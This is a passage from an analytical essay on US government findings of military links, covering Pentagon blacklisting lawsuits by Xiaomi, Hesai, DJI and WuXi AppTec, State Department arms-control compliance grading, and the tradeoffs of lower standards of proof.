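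In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, under a 1998 law. A presidential order barred Americans from buying shares in companies on the list and gave them a year to sell any they held. The D.C. District Court's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) describes the Pentagon's two-page case, which relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The first was that Xiaomi planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations. The second was that a Chinese ministry involved in military-civil fusion had supposedly named Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

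Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing on 12 March, three days before the share ban was due to start. He noted that Xiaomi's main competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI, and that Xiaomi's products would become obsolete without them. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the makers of a chilli sauce and a barley wine. Xiaomi's use of 5G and AI and the award both had likelihood ratios close to 1, since they would be about as likely if Xiaomi had nothing to do with the military.

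The Pentagon had also misquoted the law and not explained how its facts led to its conclusion. Contreras held that a company is "affiliated" with the Chinese military only if the military controls it or the two are under common ownership or control. That May, the Pentagon dropped the listing, and Contreras (2021), in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, blocked the listing of another Chinese company.

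### A wider law for Hesai and DJI

Later listings relied on Section 1260H, a 2021 law that covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. Under this law, the Pentagon can list a company that is not hiding anything, because receiving certain kinds of state help, advertising on a military procurement platform, or having premises in a military-civil fusion zone can be enough to qualify.

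Hesai makes lidar, which uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of a vehicle's surroundings. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense*, decided in July 2025, Judge Paul Friedman of the D.C. District Court upheld the company's listing as a Chinese military company. Hesai had built or was planning development centres in two zones that promoted military-civil fusion. It objected that Volvo, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business would qualify on the same grounds, but Friedman replied that the law's wording was plain. Having premises in such a zone is weak evidence of secret military work, but Congress had made it part of the definition.

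Friedman also required evidence that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry. He ruled that a product or technology with "substantial military application" was enough, even if the Chinese military neither bought nor used that company's version. He rejected the Pentagon's argument that any dual-use product was enough, because virtually every product has some military use. He also rejected Hesai's argument that only a military supplier could qualify.

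The evidence that Hesai met this test was thin. One of the Pentagon's three main sources was a business database entry that did not contain the word "military", and another was an article on lasers that did not mention Hesai. The third, a Defense One article on the military uses of lidar, briefly suggested a link between Hesai and a state-owned military electronics company. The Pentagon's lawyer said the finding was "primarily concerned with that article". Friedman also gave some weight to two lidar projects that Hesai carried out for Chinese government agencies.

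This was enough because the legal standard is low. The Pentagon needs only "substantial evidence", which is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The D.C. District Court noted that this can be less than a preponderance, so the Pentagon does not have to show that its conclusion is more likely than not. Courts defer even more on national security. The ruling therefore means that the Pentagon could reasonably decide lidar was militarily important, not that Hesai was probably working for the PLA.

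DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, lost its case before the same judge, Friedman, on 26 September 2025. The D.C. District Court's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) sets out the Pentagon's claims, including that the Chinese state owned DJI because three state-owned investors had put "an unknown amount" of money into it. Friedman rejected most of the claims, according to DroneXL (2025). But he found that DJI's drones had "substantial theoretical and actual military application", and he accepted the evidence about state subsidies, according to ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist*. He considered DJI's own ban on military use irrelevant.

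Disregarding DJI's ban on military use is reasonable if the question is whether armies can use its drones. It would be a mistake if the question were whether DJI was secretly helping them, because the ban would then be relevant, at least if DJI enforced it.

### The appeals of August 2026

Both companies appealed, and both won on some points but stayed on the list. The appeals court decided *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) on 14 August. It accepted that DJI was receiving state help. A Chinese agency with links to military planning had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks such centres receive. DJI said it had never received any through this scheme. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had, partly because the article described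 DJI's long record of obtaining other subsidies.

But the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, except the heading. Friedman had filled the gap with other facts from the public record. The appeals court ruled that he could not do this, because nobody outside the government knew whether the Pentagon had relied on those facts. It sent the issue back to him and allowed him to examine the secret version. DJI stayed on the list (DRONELIFE, 2026), and the Pentagon had already listed it again in June for additional reasons.

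Four days later, the appeals court reversed the other ruling on different grounds in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). It held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before making the listing final. The court did not consider whether the evidence was good enough, and it left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

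The Pentagon had objected that a warning would give companies time to create new firms, conceal their owners or hide their links to foreign governments in other ways. This objection is serious for a disguised programme, which might move its staff and files within days. The objection was weak in Hesai's case because the company's shares trade publicly and the Pentagon had already listed it once. Garcia left room for the government to act without warning if it can give specific reasons why notice would cause harm.

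Under the decision, the government would in effect request information before making most public accusations. A request requires less evidence than an accusation, and the reply may change the estimated probability of hidden military work before the government does anything harder to undo.

### Graded findings about states

The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses more finely graded terms for countries that may be breaking arms control agreements. A "violation" is conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a country's obligations. A "compliance concern" means there is reason to believe a country may have broken an agreement, but the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political commitments that are not legally binding, the department uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance".

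The 2025 findings on biological weapons range from violations to concerns. The department states that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It says that research by China's military medical institutions on toxins with possible weapons uses "raises concern", and that it lacks enough information to determine whether China eliminated an earlier weapons programme. Burma receives a milder finding under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence does not support the conclusion that Burma violated the treaty in 2024, but the United States is still concerned about its openness over past nuclear work.

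Iran's case is the closest to the problem of dual-use AI. The department believes that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn legitimate health research into a weapons capability if its leaders asked. It does not know whether those leaders have given any instruction to keep that option open. It also finds some of Iran's permitted work hard to distinguish from work the treaty would ban. The department treats capability, intent and evidence of a decision separately, and classes the case as a concern, not a violation.

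Unlike a list that a company is either on or off, this vocabulary lets a government raise a problem without claiming to have settled it, and move to a stronger finding later. The department also excludes findings that relate only to possible future violations, so latent capability alone does not count against a country. The INTENT framework's tiers grade how risky a laboratory is, whereas the department's terms describe how far the United States has got in deciding whether somebody broke a rule. Those terms would be hard to apply to most military AI, because usually no rule governs it.

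However, the department attaches no probabilities to its terms, so one official might report a concern at 20 percent and another at 60 percent. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the 2020 edition for writing that the United States "cannot rule out the possibility" that China had broken its promise not to test nuclear weapons. That phrase would be accurate whether the probability was 1 percent or 90 percent. The department also wrote that it did not know how many nuclear experiments of a certain kind Russia had conducted in 2019, "if any".

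In both cases the supporting details were in a classified annex, so outsiders could not judge whether the wording was fair. The federation also thought the Trump administration was using the findings to justify leaving treaties. The United States writes these reports about its rivals and also assesses its own compliance, and in 2024 it found itself fully compliant. A rival would probably give the same grades more weight if another party issued them.

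### Waiting too long

Security officials who want a low standard of proof can point to programmes like Biopreparat, which ran for years while outsiders argued about the evidence. The presidential order behind the Xiaomi listing described companies that remain "ostensibly private and civilian" while directly supporting China's military. If this is true of a company, a government that waits for proof may let that company keep buying chips and know-how that cannot be taken back. Congress has repeatedly widened the legal definition of a Chinese military company for similar reasons. In 2004 it concluded that the earlier definition overlooked "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization".

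The drone example supports part of this argument. A government that acts only when it sees both signs will catch an average of 2.4 of the 5 disguised programmes, falling to 0.4 with concealment. The firms that hide best are likely to be the ones that worry officials most. Some of the best evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message, which a government cannot publish without losing the source.

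But lowering the standard catches many more innocent firms. If the government acted on the co-author alone, it would catch 4 disguised programmes and about 28 innocent firms. Those mistakes would be tolerable if the firms only received a letter, but a public blacklist would do a lot of damage. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, as the appeals court suggested for DJI, so it does not have to go unchecked.

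### Harm by association

The harm to an innocent company can be large and quick. Xiaomi lost about $10 billion of its market value in the month after its listing, and a major European customer cancelled a planned partnership. The Pentagon's current list does not ban Americans from owning shares, but it bars companies from Pentagon contracts. A wider ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. Some companies cope better than others, and DJI remained the market leader despite several years on the list.

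WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, got about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from American customers. Several customers paused or ended work with it in the weeks after the Pentagon listed it in June 2026. A D.C. District Court judge blocked the listing on 7 August in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), after finding that the Pentagon had misdescribed its own sources in all three of its reasons for the listing.

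WuXi shares had made up 5.32 percent of an investment fund, but the Pentagon had concluded that a state-owned aircraft company held 5.32 percent of WuXi through that fund. By WuXi's calculation, the holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company. The judge compared the mistake to thinking that a household owns 5 percent of a large company because it has put 5 percent of its savings into the company's shares.

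The other two reasons concerned medical studies at Chinese hospitals, one of them run by the PLA. The Pentagon said WuXi had received government approval for the studies and carried them out with the hospitals or their universities. Its source, a table of approvals, listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk was the applicant for the study at the PLA hospital. The table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital linked to one of the universities the Pentagon had cited against WuXi. The judge observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

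WuXi had met Pentagon officials twice and answered their written questions, but it did not see the internal report behind its listing until after it sued. If the Pentagon had sent the report beforehand, WuXi could easily have corrected the 5.32 percent figure. Asking a company general questions is therefore a poor substitute for showing it the evidence. The ruling is only preliminary, and the judge did not decide that WuXi had no military links.

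The US government is usually immune from claims for damages, so a company cannot recover what it lost through a wrongful listing. An official who misses a real programme may have to explain it to Congress, while a false alarm mostly harms the company, its staff and its customers. Officials will therefore tend to set *F* too low, even if they are careful and honest about the evidence. Requiring the government to compensate wrongly listed companies would give it a reason to consider all of this harm, although it might also make officials too slow to act on a good case.

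Researchers can be harmed by much looser links, such as having a colleague at a university where another department has a PLA contract. If researchers can lose funding or a visa over a single shared paper, they will avoid such collaborations, or continue them and leave the co-author's name off. Analysts would then lose a weak but easily collected sign, and the firms with the most to hide would probably be the first to stop showing it.
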